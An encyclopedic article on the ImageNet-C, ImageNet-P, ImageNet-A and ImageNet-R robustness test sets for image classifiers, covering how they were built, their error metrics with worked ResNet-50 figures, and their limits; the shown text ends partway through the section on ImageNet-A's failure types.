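# ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R: how university test sets became standard measures of robustness in computer vision

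## Image classifiers, ImageNet and the question of robustness

ImageNet-C, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R are sets of test images that computer vision researchers use to measure how well an image classifier, a program that names the object in a picture, handles pictures unlike those it was trained on. ImageNet-C consists of photographs to which software has added noise, blur, fog or other distortions. ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs that a widely used classifier gets wrong. ImageNet-R contains paintings, toys, embroidery and other renditions of familiar objects. Dan Hendrycks, a graduate student at the University of California, Berkeley, led the work on all three between 2018 and 2020, first with Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University and then with a larger group. Google, Meta and OpenAI soon reported scores on them when presenting new vision models.

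### What a test score measures

A classifier takes the pixel values of an image, computes a score for each class on a fixed list, and picks the class with the highest score. Developers train a neural network to do this instead of writing rules for telling a lynx from a Persian cat. The network is a long chain of simple arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers run batches of labelled images, called the training set, through the network and shift the parameters slightly after each batch so that the correct classes score higher. A large network can memorise its training labels, so developers judge it on a test set of images not used in training.

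ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million labelled photographs in roughly 21,000 classes. Most research uses a version with 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, which in practice serve as the test set. The usual score is top-1 accuracy, the share of images for which the classifier's first guess is the correct label; top-1 error is the share it gets wrong. Top-5 error, a more lenient measure, is the share of images for which the correct label is not among the five highest-scoring classes. *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich, 2017) reports that top-5 error on ImageNet fell from 28.2 percent in 2010 to 6.7 percent in 2014, and cites this as a sign of how fast the field was moving. The annual ImageNet competition ended in 2017, when accuracy was levelling off.

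ImageNet's training and test images came from the same process. If $D$ is the resulting distribution of images and labels, and $f$ is the classifier, then test accuracy estimates $P_{(x,y)\sim D}(f(x)=y)$, the chance that $f$ correctly labels a new image from $D$. It puts no limit on how badly $f$ does on other kinds of images. A classifier can even score well by relying on coincidences in the data. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) points out that ImageNet's pictures of nails tend to have wood in the background, and that hummingbird feeders tend to appear alongside hummingbirds. A network that uses the wood to recognize nails gains accuracy on both the training and test sets, because the coincidence holds in both, so its test accuracy cannot reveal the problem.

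A distribution shift is a difference in kind between the data used to train a model and the data it receives later. Data from the training distribution are in-distribution, and all other data are out-of-distribution, or OOD. The difference can be obvious, as when a classifier trained on photographs receives a cartoon. (ImageNet's annotators had instructions to collect only photos.) It can also be hard to see. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) mentions classifiers of diabetic eye disease that were tuned in the laboratory and performed worse when health workers in Thailand used them in the clinic. It also describes how Benjamin Recht and colleagues tried to rebuild the ImageNet test set from scratch and found that accuracy on the copy dropped by 11 to 14 percent across many networks. Logan Engstrom and colleagues later found a statistical bias in the way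 Recht's group had built the copy, and estimated the drop at 3.6 percent after correcting for it. By that estimate, much of the original drop came from the way the test set was built, and a large drop on any new test set could have a similar cause.

Researchers can create a synthetic shift in a controlled way by altering existing images with software, or a natural shift by collecting different, unmodified images. ImageNet-C uses synthetic shifts, while ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R use natural ones.

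### Average cases and worst cases

In 2018 most vision researchers who spoke of robustness meant something else. They were studying adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker designs to make a model fail. In the standard version the attacker computes a change to the pixels, usually too small for a person to notice, that pushes a particular model to a wrong answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, remarked that the literature often treated "robustness" and "adversarial robustness" as the same thing, and set two definitions side by side:

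$$\text{corruption robustness} = \mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\right]$$

$$\text{adversarial robustness} = \min_{\|\delta\|_p<b} P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

In the first, $c$ is a common corruption such as fog or motion blur, drawn from a set $C$ at roughly its real-world frequency, and the result is an average. In the second, $\delta$ is a change to the pixels no larger than a small bound $b$, and the result is the accuracy after the most damaging such change. (Taken literally, the formula uses one $\delta$ for all images, but in practice attackers compute a new one for each.) Fog is not chosen to exploit a network's weak points, so a model might do well by the first measure and terribly by the second. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that speech researchers had long prioritized street noise and background chatter over adversarial audio because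 such noise is always present.

The title *Natural Adversarial Examples* somewhat blurs the distinction between adversarial attacks and distribution shift. Its justification goes back to Justin Gilmer and colleagues, who argued that a real attacker can submit an ordinary picture that the classifier already gets wrong, without computing anything. But ImageNet-A contains no computed perturbations, and it is best understood as a measure of performance under distribution shift, which is how the 2021 version of the paper presents it.

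### The networks that recur

Nearly every study of these test sets uses some of the same models. AlexNet, with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet competition in 2012, is a convolutional network. It slides small filters across the image, so each filter responds to the same edge or texture wherever it occurs. ResNet-50, from 2015, has fifty layers, 25.5 million parameters and shortcut connections that carry signals past some of the layers. It became the default model for experiments. Hendrycks and Dietterich measured its top-1 error on ordinary ImageNet images at 23.9 percent, against 43.5 percent for AlexNet. Larger ResNets keep the design and add layers (ResNet-152 has about 60 million parameters), while ResNeXts divide the filters in each layer into parallel groups, and a large one has 88 million parameters. EfficientNets, which Google introduced in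 2019, increase depth, width and image resolution together in fixed proportions to get more accuracy from a given amount of computation. Vision transformers, which Google introduced in 2020, cut the image into patches and compute relations between all pairs of patches, largely in place of convolutions.

### Why AI safety researchers cared

Dietterich made the case for robustness before ImageNet-C existed. In February 2016 he gave a speech as president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, which was published the following year. He said that AI had so far worked mostly in low-stakes jobs such as recommendation and advertising, and was now moving into cars, surgery, power grids, stock trading and weapons. Systems used there meet what he called unknown unknowns, aspects of the world that their models leave out. His example was a car that fails to start because there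 is a potato in the tail pipe. Designers cannot list everything in advance, and they would not want to, because a model of everything would need an enormous amount of training data. In learning theory, roughly speaking, error rises with the complexity of a model and falls with the amount of training data. The abstract of a talk he gave the next year, Galois' *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Anomaly Detection* (2017), includes the blunter complaint that virtually all AI research had concentrated on raw performance.

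*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei and five co-authors released in June 2016, listed distributional shift among five practical research problems. One of its examples is a cleaning robot whose habits, harmless in an office, might be dangerous on a factory floor. The authors worried especially that a learned system can do badly on unfamiliar inputs while remaining highly confident, so that nobody gets a warning. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, reports a similar failure in experiments by Dietterich's group. When the group gave a standard learning algorithm objects from classes it had never trained on, the algorithm assigned them to familiar classes, and more training data of the same kind made it more confident in these wrong answers.

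In a press release from Oregon State University, Dietterich said that basic mistakes, breakdowns and cyberattacks were more realistic dangers of AI than machines that run amok. The release followed Elon Musk's gift of 10 million dollars to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. The gift paid in part for research on such ordinary failures. According to the institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, the resulting programme planned to give about 7 million dollars to 37 teams, at a time when Musk, Bill Gates and Stephen Hawking were warning of possibly disastrous consequences from powerful AI.

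Dietterich's share was 200,000 dollars for a project on detecting anomalies. In their 2019 paper, Hendrycks and Dietterich thank the institute for a grant without saying which. It was probably this one, because Hendrycks co-authored a 2018 conference paper on detecting unfamiliar objects that is credited to the project on Kumar's page, which the institute later extended. The project matches ImageNet-C only loosely, since it dealt mainly with objects from unknown classes, whereas ImageNet-C shows known objects through noise and fog. However, the project's technical abstract also promises safe behaviour under arbitrary changes in the input distribution.

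### From a 2018 draft to three test sets

In an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, *GELU, MMLU, & X-Risk Defense in Depth, with the Great Dan Hendrycks*, Hendrycks says he wanted to write one ordinary machine-learning paper before he turned to safety, wrote it in 2016, and has worked on safety since. His early papers were mostly about vision because image tasks were then the main way to assess progress in deep learning.

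The first draft of the ImageNet-C paper, *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2018), appeared in July 2018. It lists Hendrycks at Berkeley, with a footnote that he did the work at Oregon State, so the usual description of ImageNet-C as a Berkeley product is not quite right. The draft paired the damaged photographs with Icons-50, a set of 10,000 icons in 50 classes from companies such as Apple, Samsung, Google and Microsoft. Hendrycks and Dietterich trained networks on every style except Microsoft's flat graphics and tested them on the Microsoft icons. A ResNet got 58.3 percent right, compared with 97.2 percent when the held-out images were alternative versions of icons whose style the network had already trained on. The classes were the same in both tests, and they attributed the gap to poor robustness to style rather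 than a lack of training data.

The 2019 conference paper replaced Icons-50 with ImageNet-P, which tests whether a classifier's answer stays the same while an image changes slightly from frame to frame. Whatever the reason for the change, it made testing easier. Icons-50 required researchers to train a network on icons first, while any existing ImageNet classifier could be run directly on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. In his dissertation, *Machine Learning Safety*, Hendrycks (2022) counts this among the choices that helped the field. Two others were fixing the list of corruptions, which kept researchers from picking the ones that favoured their method, and making the list long, which made the benchmark harder to game. The concern about cherry-picking already appears in the 2018 draft, so it was not added in hindsight.

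ImageNet-A followed in July 2019. Hendrycks's co-authors were Kevin Zhao of the University of Washington, Steven Basart of the University of Chicago, and Jacob Steinhardt and Dawn Song of Berkeley. Steinhardt had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five others, and he and Song later chaired Hendrycks's dissertation committee. The set drew press attention within days. The Next Web's headline, *AI fails to recognize these nature images 98% of the time* (2019), is accurate for some networks but easy to misread. The team had kept only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified, so low scores for similar networks were to be expected. By the time *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) appeared at a major vision conference, it also included a companion set, ImageNet-O, for testing whether a model can flag objects outside its classes.

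Thirteen authors at Berkeley, Chicago and Google released ImageNet-R in June 2020. Like the earlier Icons-50, it tested how well classifiers handle changes in style, but its renditions could be used to test any ImageNet classifier.

| Test set | Year | Contents | Size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icons-50 | 2018 | Icons in the styles of different technology companies | 10,000 images, 50 classes | Accuracy on a held-out style or subtype |
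| ImageNet-C | 2018 | ImageNet photographs with software-made damage | 50,000 photographs, each in 75 damaged versions | Mean corruption error (mCE), relative to AlexNet; lower is better |
| ImageNet-P | 2019 | Sequences of slightly changing ImageNet photographs | 10 types of change, over 30 frames per sequence | Mean flip rate, relative to AlexNet; lower is better |
| ImageNet-A | 2019 | Unaltered photographs that a ResNet-50 gets wrong | 7,500 images, 200 classes | Top-1 accuracy |
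| ImageNet-R | 2020 | Paintings, toys, sculptures and other renditions | 30,000 images, 200 classes | Top-1 accuracy or error |
| ImageNet-O | 2021 | Objects outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes | 2,000 images | Area under the precision-recall curve for detecting them; higher is better |

Researchers have since used these sets in different ways, and some of the results are stronger evidence than others. Controlled training experiments give the clearest evidence about causes, because a group changes one factor, such as the amount of data, and holds the rest fixed. Developers' own reports cover much larger models, but several factors usually change at once, and the developer decides which scores to publish. Some groups have run hundreds of existing models through the same code to test whether accuracy on shifted images simply follows ordinary accuracy, and others have varied the training data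 to explain the exceptions. Label audits and trials with human observers help show whether the test images are fair, and photographs from actual use help show whether the scores carry over to practice. The correlation between these scores and general capability also matters, because it affects whether a better score is evidence of progress on safety at all.

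## ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P: photographs damaged by software

Hendrycks and Dietterich made ImageNet-C by running each of the 50,000 ImageNet validation images through fifteen damage programs at five strengths. This produced 75 damaged copies of each photograph, 3.75 million images in all, with the same labels as the originals. Researchers test a trained classifier by running it on the damaged copies and counting its mistakes.

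### Fifteen kinds of damage

The corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital. Most of them imitate something that happens in or in front of a camera. Gaussian noise resembles the grain of a picture taken in low light. Shot noise occurs because light arrives in discrete units, and impulse noise scatters wrongly coloured pixels over the image, as bit errors do. Zoom blur appears when a camera moves rapidly toward an object, and frost is ice on a lens or window. In the digital group, pixelation occurs when software enlarges a low-resolution image, and an elastic transformation stretches or squeezes small regions.

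The programs that corrupt the photographs are short. In YAMLE, a software package that includes an adapted copy of them, each corruption has a list of five preset strengths. For Gaussian noise, which adds a random number to every pixel value, the strengths are standard deviations. They range from 0.04 to 0.18 in the edition for 64-pixel images, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. To make fog, the program starts with a coarse grid of values and fills in the midpoints with the average of their neighbours plus a random offset. It then halves the spacing, shrinks the offset and repeats until every pixel has a value, which gives a cloudy texture to lay over the photograph. The program generates a new texture for each photograph because real fog varies even at a fixed thickness.

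None of these programs takes any account of the classifier under test, so the same files serve for every network. (A worst-case test needs new attack images for each network, and a better search can lower a score that looked safe.) Before any rescaling, the result is a plain average:

$$\frac{1}{75}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(c_s(x))=y\big)$$

Here $c_s$ is corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The average weights every corruption equally, whereas Hendrycks and Dietterich's initial definition of corruption robustness weights each one by its real-world frequency. Frosted glass therefore counts as much as JPEG compression, although most photographs on the web have been JPEG-compressed and few photographers shoot through frosted glass. The average can also hide total failure on one corruption, since a network that got every snowy picture wrong could still be right on fourteen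 fifteenths of the set.

### The rule about training

Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to test whether networks could handle unfamiliar kinds of damage, as people easily do with a new Instagram filter. A network that trains on artificial fog will do better on artificial fog, but that improvement is poor evidence of how it will handle other damage. Their 2018 draft therefore ruled out training on any of the 75 corruptions. By 2019 they only discouraged it and asked researchers to state clearly whether they had done it. Researchers could use any other training data, along with other distortions such as uniform noise and the usual random cropping and mirroring.

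ImageNet-C includes four extra corruptions, one per group, that researchers can use to tune their methods. Speckle noise is stronger on bright pixels, Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, spatter imitates rain or mud on the lens, and saturate makes colours stronger or weaker.

The rule protects the test only to the extent that the fifteen corruptions differ from what researchers may train on. In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019) trained copies of a ResNet-18 on one kind of noise each, then divided each copy's accuracy on noisy images by its accuracy on clean ones. An ordinary network scored 0.81 on Gaussian noise and 0.79 on salt-and-pepper noise, the black-and-white version of impulse noise. A network trained on speckle noise scored 0.97 and 0.96. Speckle noise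 is one of the four extra corruptions, so a researcher could follow the rule and still prepare a network for much of the noise group.

It is less certain how far this holds on the full set, because Laugros and his co-authors used only five broad animal classes and mild noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier trained a ResNet-50 to give the same class probabilities for an image with and without uniform noise, and found no gain even on the noise corruptions. *NoisyMix* (2022) presents a training method that uses noise, and it gives a second ImageNet-C score without the noise corruptions, which seems a sensible precaution for any method of this kind.

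### Corruption error and mCE

Let $E_{s,c}^{f}$ be the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, and let $\bar{E}_c^{f}$ be the average of these errors over the five severities. The corruption error divides this average by AlexNet's average on the same corruption. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average over the fifteen corruptions:

$$\text{CE}_c^{f}=\frac{\bar{E}_c^{f}}{\bar{E}_c^{\text{AlexNet}}},\qquad \text{mCE}^{f}=\frac{\text{CE}_1^{f}+\text{CE}_2^{f}+\dots+\text{CE}_{15}^{f}}{15}$$

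Researchers usually multiply the result by 100, which puts AlexNet at exactly 100. These are the values that Hendrycks and Dietterich published for ResNet-50, next to the AlexNet error rates they divided by:

| Group | Corruption | AlexNet's average error (%) | ResNet-50's corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 80 |
| Noise | Shot noise | 89.4 | 82 |
| Noise | Impulse noise | 92.3 | 83 |
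| Blur | Defocus blur | 82.0 | 75 |
| Blur | Frosted glass blur | 82.6 | 89 |
| Blur | Motion blur | 78.6 | 78 |
| Blur | Zoom blur | 79.8 | 80 |
| Weather | Snow | 86.7 | 78 |
| Weather | Frost | 82.7 | 75 |
| Weather | Fog | 81.9 | 66 |
| Weather | Brightness | 56.5 | 57 |
| Digital | Contrast | 85.3 | 71 |
| Digital | Elastic transformation | 64.6 | 85 |
| Digital | Pixelation | 71.8 | 77 |
| Digital | JPEG compression | 60.7 | 77 |

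The fifteen corruption errors add up to 1,153, an average of 76.9. The published mCE is 76.7 because Hendrycks and Dietterich averaged the values before rounding them.

ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7 means that it makes about 77 percent as many errors as AlexNet, averaged over the corruptions. Multiplying the last two columns of the table gives the actual error rates on the damaged images, which are about 61 percent for ResNet-50 and 79 percent for AlexNet. An mCE can exceed 100. SqueezeNet, a very compact network with slightly lower error than AlexNet on clean images, has an mCE of 104.4, partly because it does so badly on JPEG-compressed images (a corruption error of 134).

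Hendrycks and Dietterich divided by AlexNet's error to put easy and hard corruptions on a common scale, since fog usually hides an object more than a change of brightness does. The division also changes how much each corruption counts. One percentage point of error adds $1/56.5$ to the corruption error on brightness and $1/92.3$ on impulse noise, so a mistake on a brightened picture counts about 1.6 times as much. If network A's error is 10 points lower than network B's on brightness, 15 points higher on impulse noise, and the same on everything else, network B makes fewer mistakes in total. Yet network B has the higher mCE, because $10/56.5$ is larger than $15/92.3$. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline will do, even an imaginary one that is always wrong, which would turn the mCE into an ordinary average error. Any baseline does give a common scale, but the choice can change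 which of two close models ranks higher.

### Relative mCE

A network can have a low mCE simply because it is accurate to begin with. The relative corruption error measures how much a network loses when the damage arrives, by subtracting its error on clean images first:

$$\text{Relative CE}_c^{f}=\frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{f}-E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\big)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5}\big(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}-E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\big)}$$

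The relative mCE is the average of the relative corruption errors over the fifteen corruptions. The 2019 paper prints the formula for relative corruption error without the inner brackets, which taken literally means subtracting the clean error once instead of five times. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues, 2023) includes the brackets, and its version is the one that reproduces the published figures. On Gaussian noise, ResNet-50's average error is 70.9 percent, so its relative corruption error is $(70.9-23.9)/(88.6-43.5)$, or 1.04, which matches the 104 in the 2019 paper.

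Accuracy on clean images does not always predict which network will do better on damaged ones. DenseNet-121, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of many earlier layers, has a slightly higher clean error than ResNet-50, 25.6 percent against 23.9, but a lower mCE, 73.4 against 76.7. Its accuracy therefore drops less when images are damaged, and its relative mCE is 92.8 against 105.0. The two corruption scores can also move in opposite directions. From ResNet-18 to ResNet-50, the mCE falls from 84.7 to 76.7 while the relative mCE rises from 103.9 to 105.0.

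The weights in the relative score are more uneven than those in the mCE. AlexNet loses 13 points to brightness changes and almost 49 to impulse noise, so a point lost on brightness counts nearly four times as much as one lost on impulse noise. SqueezeNet's relative corruption error on JPEG compression is 229, mainly because AlexNet loses so little there. A single extreme value can move the average, so the relative mCE is best read alongside the fifteen numbers it averages.

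### What the first networks scored

Hendrycks and Dietterich tested networks from several years of research. The VGG networks below date from 2014 and stack many layers of small filters. "BN" marks batch normalization, a step that rescales the signals inside a network. The last column gives ImageNet-P scores, which measure how often a network's prediction changes. Lower scores are better throughout.

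| Network | Clean error (%) | mCE | Relative mCE | Mean flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 41.8 | 104.4 | 117.9 | 112.6 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0 | 93.5 | 123.3 | 74.9 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6 | 88.9 | 122.9 | 66.9 |
| VGG-19 with BN | 25.8 | 81.6 | 111.1 | 65.1 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2 | 84.7 | 103.9 | 72.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9 | 76.7 | 105.0 | 58.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6 | 73.4 | 92.8 | 56.4 |
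| DenseNet-161 | 22.9 | 66.4 | 84.6 | 46.9 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9 | 68.2 | 88.6 | 52.4 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 21.0 | 62.2 | 80.1 | 43.2 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the error on clean images fell by almost half and the mCE fell by 23 points, but the relative mCE rose slightly. Damage to the images lowered AlexNet's accuracy by about 35 percentage points and ResNet-50's by about 37. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy on clean images explained most of the improvement on damaged ones, and that robustness itself had barely changed. They called the supposedly superhuman classifiers of the day "decidedly subhuman", relying on earlier studies of human performance because they ran no trials with people.

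This conclusion depends on measuring loss by subtraction. AlexNet classifies only 56.5 percent of clean images correctly, so it has less accuracy to lose than ResNet-50, which classifies 76.1 percent correctly. Laugros and colleagues instead divide accuracy on damaged images by accuracy on clean ones. By that measure, AlexNet keeps about 37 percent of its accuracy and ResNet-50 about 51 percent, which is a clear improvement. Both measures are valid, but the paper's best-known finding, that years of work on network design had barely improved robustness, is safer as a statement about relative mCE than about robustness in general.

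It also stops at ResNet. The newer DenseNets and ResNeXts in the same table improve on both scores, and within each family the larger network does better. Going from ResNeXt-50 to ResNeXt-101 lowers the clean error by only 1.9 points but the mCE by 6.0, from 68.2 to 62.2. Hendrycks and Dietterich thought simpler networks might generalize better, so they tried CondenseNets, which save computation by pruning connections, but these did not help. One had a clean error of 26.3 percent and an mCE of 80.8, and a more heavily pruned version did worse, with 28.9 percent and 84.6.

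They expected that even deeper and wider networks might be more robust. The evidence for this was weak because it came from a few existing networks that differed in design as well as size. Wang and colleagues later tested a much broader range of models on ImageNet-C and related sets, and found that robustness does not necessarily grow with the size of the model or its training data. They judged the gains of large models negligible relative to the computation required, which still allows for some improvement.

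The first experiments also showed why ImageNet-C needed many kinds of corruption. Hendrycks and Dietterich put a standard noise-removal filter in front of ResNet-50, which should have helped with the fifth of the set that contains noise, but the mCE rose from 76.7 to 82.1. The filter probably removed fine detail from pictures with little or no noise, which hurt the overall score more than the gains on noisy pictures helped it. If they had tested only on noise, they might have recommended the filter. They had more success changing how a network trains, the approach that most later work on ImageNet-C took.

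### ImageNet-P and the flickering classifier

ImageNet-P tests the stability of a classifier's answers, a property that Hendrycks and Dietterich call perturbation robustness and define as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon\sim\mathcal{E}}\left[P_{(x,y)\sim D}\big(f(\varepsilon(x))=f(x)\big)\right]$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small change drawn from a set $\mathcal{E}$. The correct label $y$ plays no part in the comparison. A program that called every picture a toaster would be perfectly stable, so the score means little without an accuracy figure next to it.

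For each validation image the set has ten short sequences of more than 30 frames. In the translation sequence the picture slides sideways by one pixel per frame. Others rotate it, tilt it, change its scale or brightness, or add a little more blur or snow at each step. If there are $m$ sequences of $n$ frames for a change $p$, and the answer changes $k_i$ times in the course of sequence $i$, the flip probability is the share of all steps at which it changes:

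$$\text{FP}_p^{f}=\frac{k_1+k_2+\dots+k_m}{m(n-1)}$$

The two noise sequences use a different comparison because each frame has fresh noise instead of building on the previous frame. For these sequences, $k_i$ is the number of later frames whose answer differs from the answer for the clean first frame. Dividing a model's flip probability by AlexNet's gives its flip rate, and the average over the ten changes is the mean flip rate.

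The networks changed their predictions surprisingly often. In the sequences that change scale, ResNet-18 changed its first guess at 15.6 percent of the steps, or between four and five times in thirty steps showing a single object. AlexNet's figure was 23.5 percent. The flip rate is expressed as a percentage of AlexNet's figure, so ResNet-18 scores 66. Another score, the top-5 distance, measures how much the ranking of a network's top five guesses changes between frames, and it does not always agree with the flip rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich write that batch normalization made VGG-19 less robust to perturbations. That is true of the mean top-5 distance, which rose from 78.6 to 80.5, but the mean flip rate improved slightly, from 66.9 to 65.1.

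### Why ImageNet-P faded

At first, outside researchers used both sets. *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019), for example, reports scores on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-P. Researchers later used ImageNet-P less than ImageNet-C. Ecosyste.ms' *Corruption and Perturbation Robustness*, a copy of the front page of Hendrycks's code repository, has a leaderboard for each set. Besides the ordinary ResNet-50, the ImageNet-C leaderboard lists nine methods and the ImageNet-P leaderboard lists two, the more recent from a 2020 conference. *RobustART* (2021), *NoisyMix* and the survey by Wang and colleagues do include ImageNet-P.

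Nobody seems to have written down why this happened, but the two papers and the repository suggest some reasons. ImageNet-P takes more computation to use. It has ten sequences of more than 30 frames for each of 50,000 images, or over 15 million frames, at least four times as many as the images in ImageNet-C, and researchers must first decode them from video files. The scores are also harder to explain and compare. The noise sequences need their own way of counting flips, and *RobustART* uses a flip probability that it does not divide by AlexNet's, so its figures are not directly comparable with published flip rates.

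The most important reason is probably that the extra work gave little new information. Sorting the eleven networks in the table above by mCE gives the same order as sorting them by mean flip rate, except that ResNet-18 and VGG-19 change places. Hendrycks and Dietterich did find that networks built to process an image at several scales at once did better on ImageNet-C with no noticeable gain on ImageNet-P. Even so, a researcher with a new method and limited computing time could reasonably report only the mCE.

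Later papers applied the idea of counting flips to other data. Shankar, Ramanan and colleagues (2021), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, applied it to real video, where nearby frames differ because something in the scene has moved. They collected 57,897 frames in 3,139 groups, and human experts checked that the frames in each group looked alike. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) applies an "instance flip rate" to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. It adds a stricter measure, the share of images for which at least one of the changes tried alters the answer, which is closer to the worst case than an average is.

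Newer networks can also be unstable. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six large models from OpenAI and Meta with nine common types of image edit, such as JPEG compression and contrast changes. They examined how the edits changed the embedding, the list of numbers that a model computes from an image and passes to other software, and found that the models were generally not robust.

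### What software-made damage can show

Every image in ImageNet-C has an undamaged twin with the same object, the same background and the same label. If a classifier gets the original right and the foggy copy wrong, the fog is responsible. New photographs do not allow this inference so easily, as the attempt by Recht's group to rebuild the ImageNet test set showed. The five severities add a second form of control, because they let a researcher see whether a network degrades gradually or collapses at a certain strength. (At the highest strengths, the object does have to remain visible for the label to be fair.)

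The test is also easy to repeat. The repository copied by Ecosyste.ms strongly recommends using the stored images instead of damaging the photographs again, so that everyone tests on identical files. These files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture in the Gaussian noise set also has slight JPEG damage. TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, offers a version that generates the damage on the user's computer but fixes the random numbers, so the result is the same each time. Differences in code and image resolution can still change a score.

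ImageNet-C's weak point is its choice of corruptions. Seven of the fifteen are noises or blurs, and Laugros and colleagues argue that this counts the same ability several times. They trained a network on defocus blur alone, and its score rose from 0.74 to 0.98 on frosted glass blur and from 0.74 to 0.94 on motion blur. If that holds for full-sized ImageNet networks, nearly half of the mCE depends on two abilities. The evidence is mixed, since Hendrycks and Dietterich cite a study by Igor Vasiljevic and colleagues in which training on one type of blur was not enough to handle the others. Laugros and colleagues also complain that ImageNet-C has no hidden objects, shifts or rotations. ImageNet-P includes shifts and rotations, so its decline left a gap in routine testing.

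Other groups have built sets to cover what ImageNet-C leaves out, and Wang and colleagues describe several. ImageNet-C̄ (read "C-bar") has ten corruptions that look as unlike the original ones as possible. Continuously Changing Corruptions combines corruptions in pairs and varies them over time, whereas a picture in ImageNet-C has one main defect at a fixed strength. ImageNet-3DCC takes the geometry of the scene into account, which matters for fog because real fog hides a distant hill more than a nearby dog. The fog in ImageNet-C is a flat layer that is equally likely to cover either.

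Software also cannot reproduce the other differences between pictures taken in bad weather and in sunshine, such as wet roads, headlights and people in heavy coats. Researchers have to test many models to find out whether those that score well on artificial damage also score well on natural photographs. The test also depends on the damage being new to the network. That was a fair assumption for networks trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, but it is much less safe for models trained on billions of pictures from the web, many of which are blurred, foggy or badly compressed. A later test set, LAION-C, addresses this problem.

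## ImageNet-A, ImageNet-O and ImageNet-R: pictures found in the world

Real photographs contain the wet roads and heavy coats that software leaves out, but the choice of which photographs to include affects the score. For ImageNet-A, Hendrycks's group kept photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, a method they call adversarial filtration. For ImageNet-R, a larger group collected pictures by style and didn't use a classifier to select them. Developers often report the two scores together, although the scores are different kinds of measure.

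### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks and colleagues reasoned that removing every photograph a good classifier got right would also remove those it could classify by a simple shortcut, such as recognizing a typical background.

The researchers first chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes so that confusing any two of them would be a serious error, like mistaking a Persian cat for a candle rather than a Norwich terrier for a Norfolk terrier. They left out rare classes such as snow leopards, products that had changed a lot since 2012 such as iPods, vague classes such as "spiral", and classes that usually form the background, such as valleys. They also removed some classes that tend to overlap with others, keeping bees but dropping honeycombs, bee houses and bee-eaters.

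The photographs came from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, a website where users post and label pictures of wildlife. ImageNet's own test set was too small, since for some classes no photograph would have survived the filter. The filter consisted of two ResNet-50s trained on the full ImageNet. The team trained one further on the 200 classes alone, and for the other they ignored the scores of the remaining 800 classes. They ran both networks on ten crops of each photograph and deleted the photograph if the networks got even one crop right. They also deleted it if either network gave the correct class more than 15 percent confidence, which removed photographs the networks nearly got right.

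Some mistakes, such as confusing lynxes with Persian cats, were far more common than others, so the team kept at most 15 photographs for each mistake. Graduate students then spent several months picking out clear, correctly labelled photographs. They memorized the classes so they could reject pictures containing objects from more than one.

For dragonflies, the team downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. The two networks eliminated all but 8,925, and the limit of 15 photographs per wrong answer reduced these to 1,452. The networks must therefore have mistaken dragonflies for at least 97 other things. The students kept 80 photographs, about one in a thousand of the original download, and could have picked hundreds more with more time. ImageNet-A contains 7,500 photographs selected this way, so a classifier's score on it is a poor guide to how often it fails on ordinary photographs.

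ImageNet-A as a whole is also statistically unlike ImageNet. The Fréchet inception distance, which compares two image collections by the features a neural network computes from them, is about 1 between ImageNet's validation and test sets and about 50 between either of these and ImageNet-A. That is a large shift, but the measure may exaggerate it, because it relies on a network's features and the team chose photographs that confuse networks.

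### What goes wrong in the pictures

The team looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and described several kinds of mistake. Many involve the background, as with the wood behind nails. Networks also associate snow with shovels, leafy branches with white-headed capuchin monkeys, and dumpsters with garbage trucks. Other mistakes involve colour and texture. One network labelled an image a banana with high confidence, then labelled it correctly after the team altered the colours.

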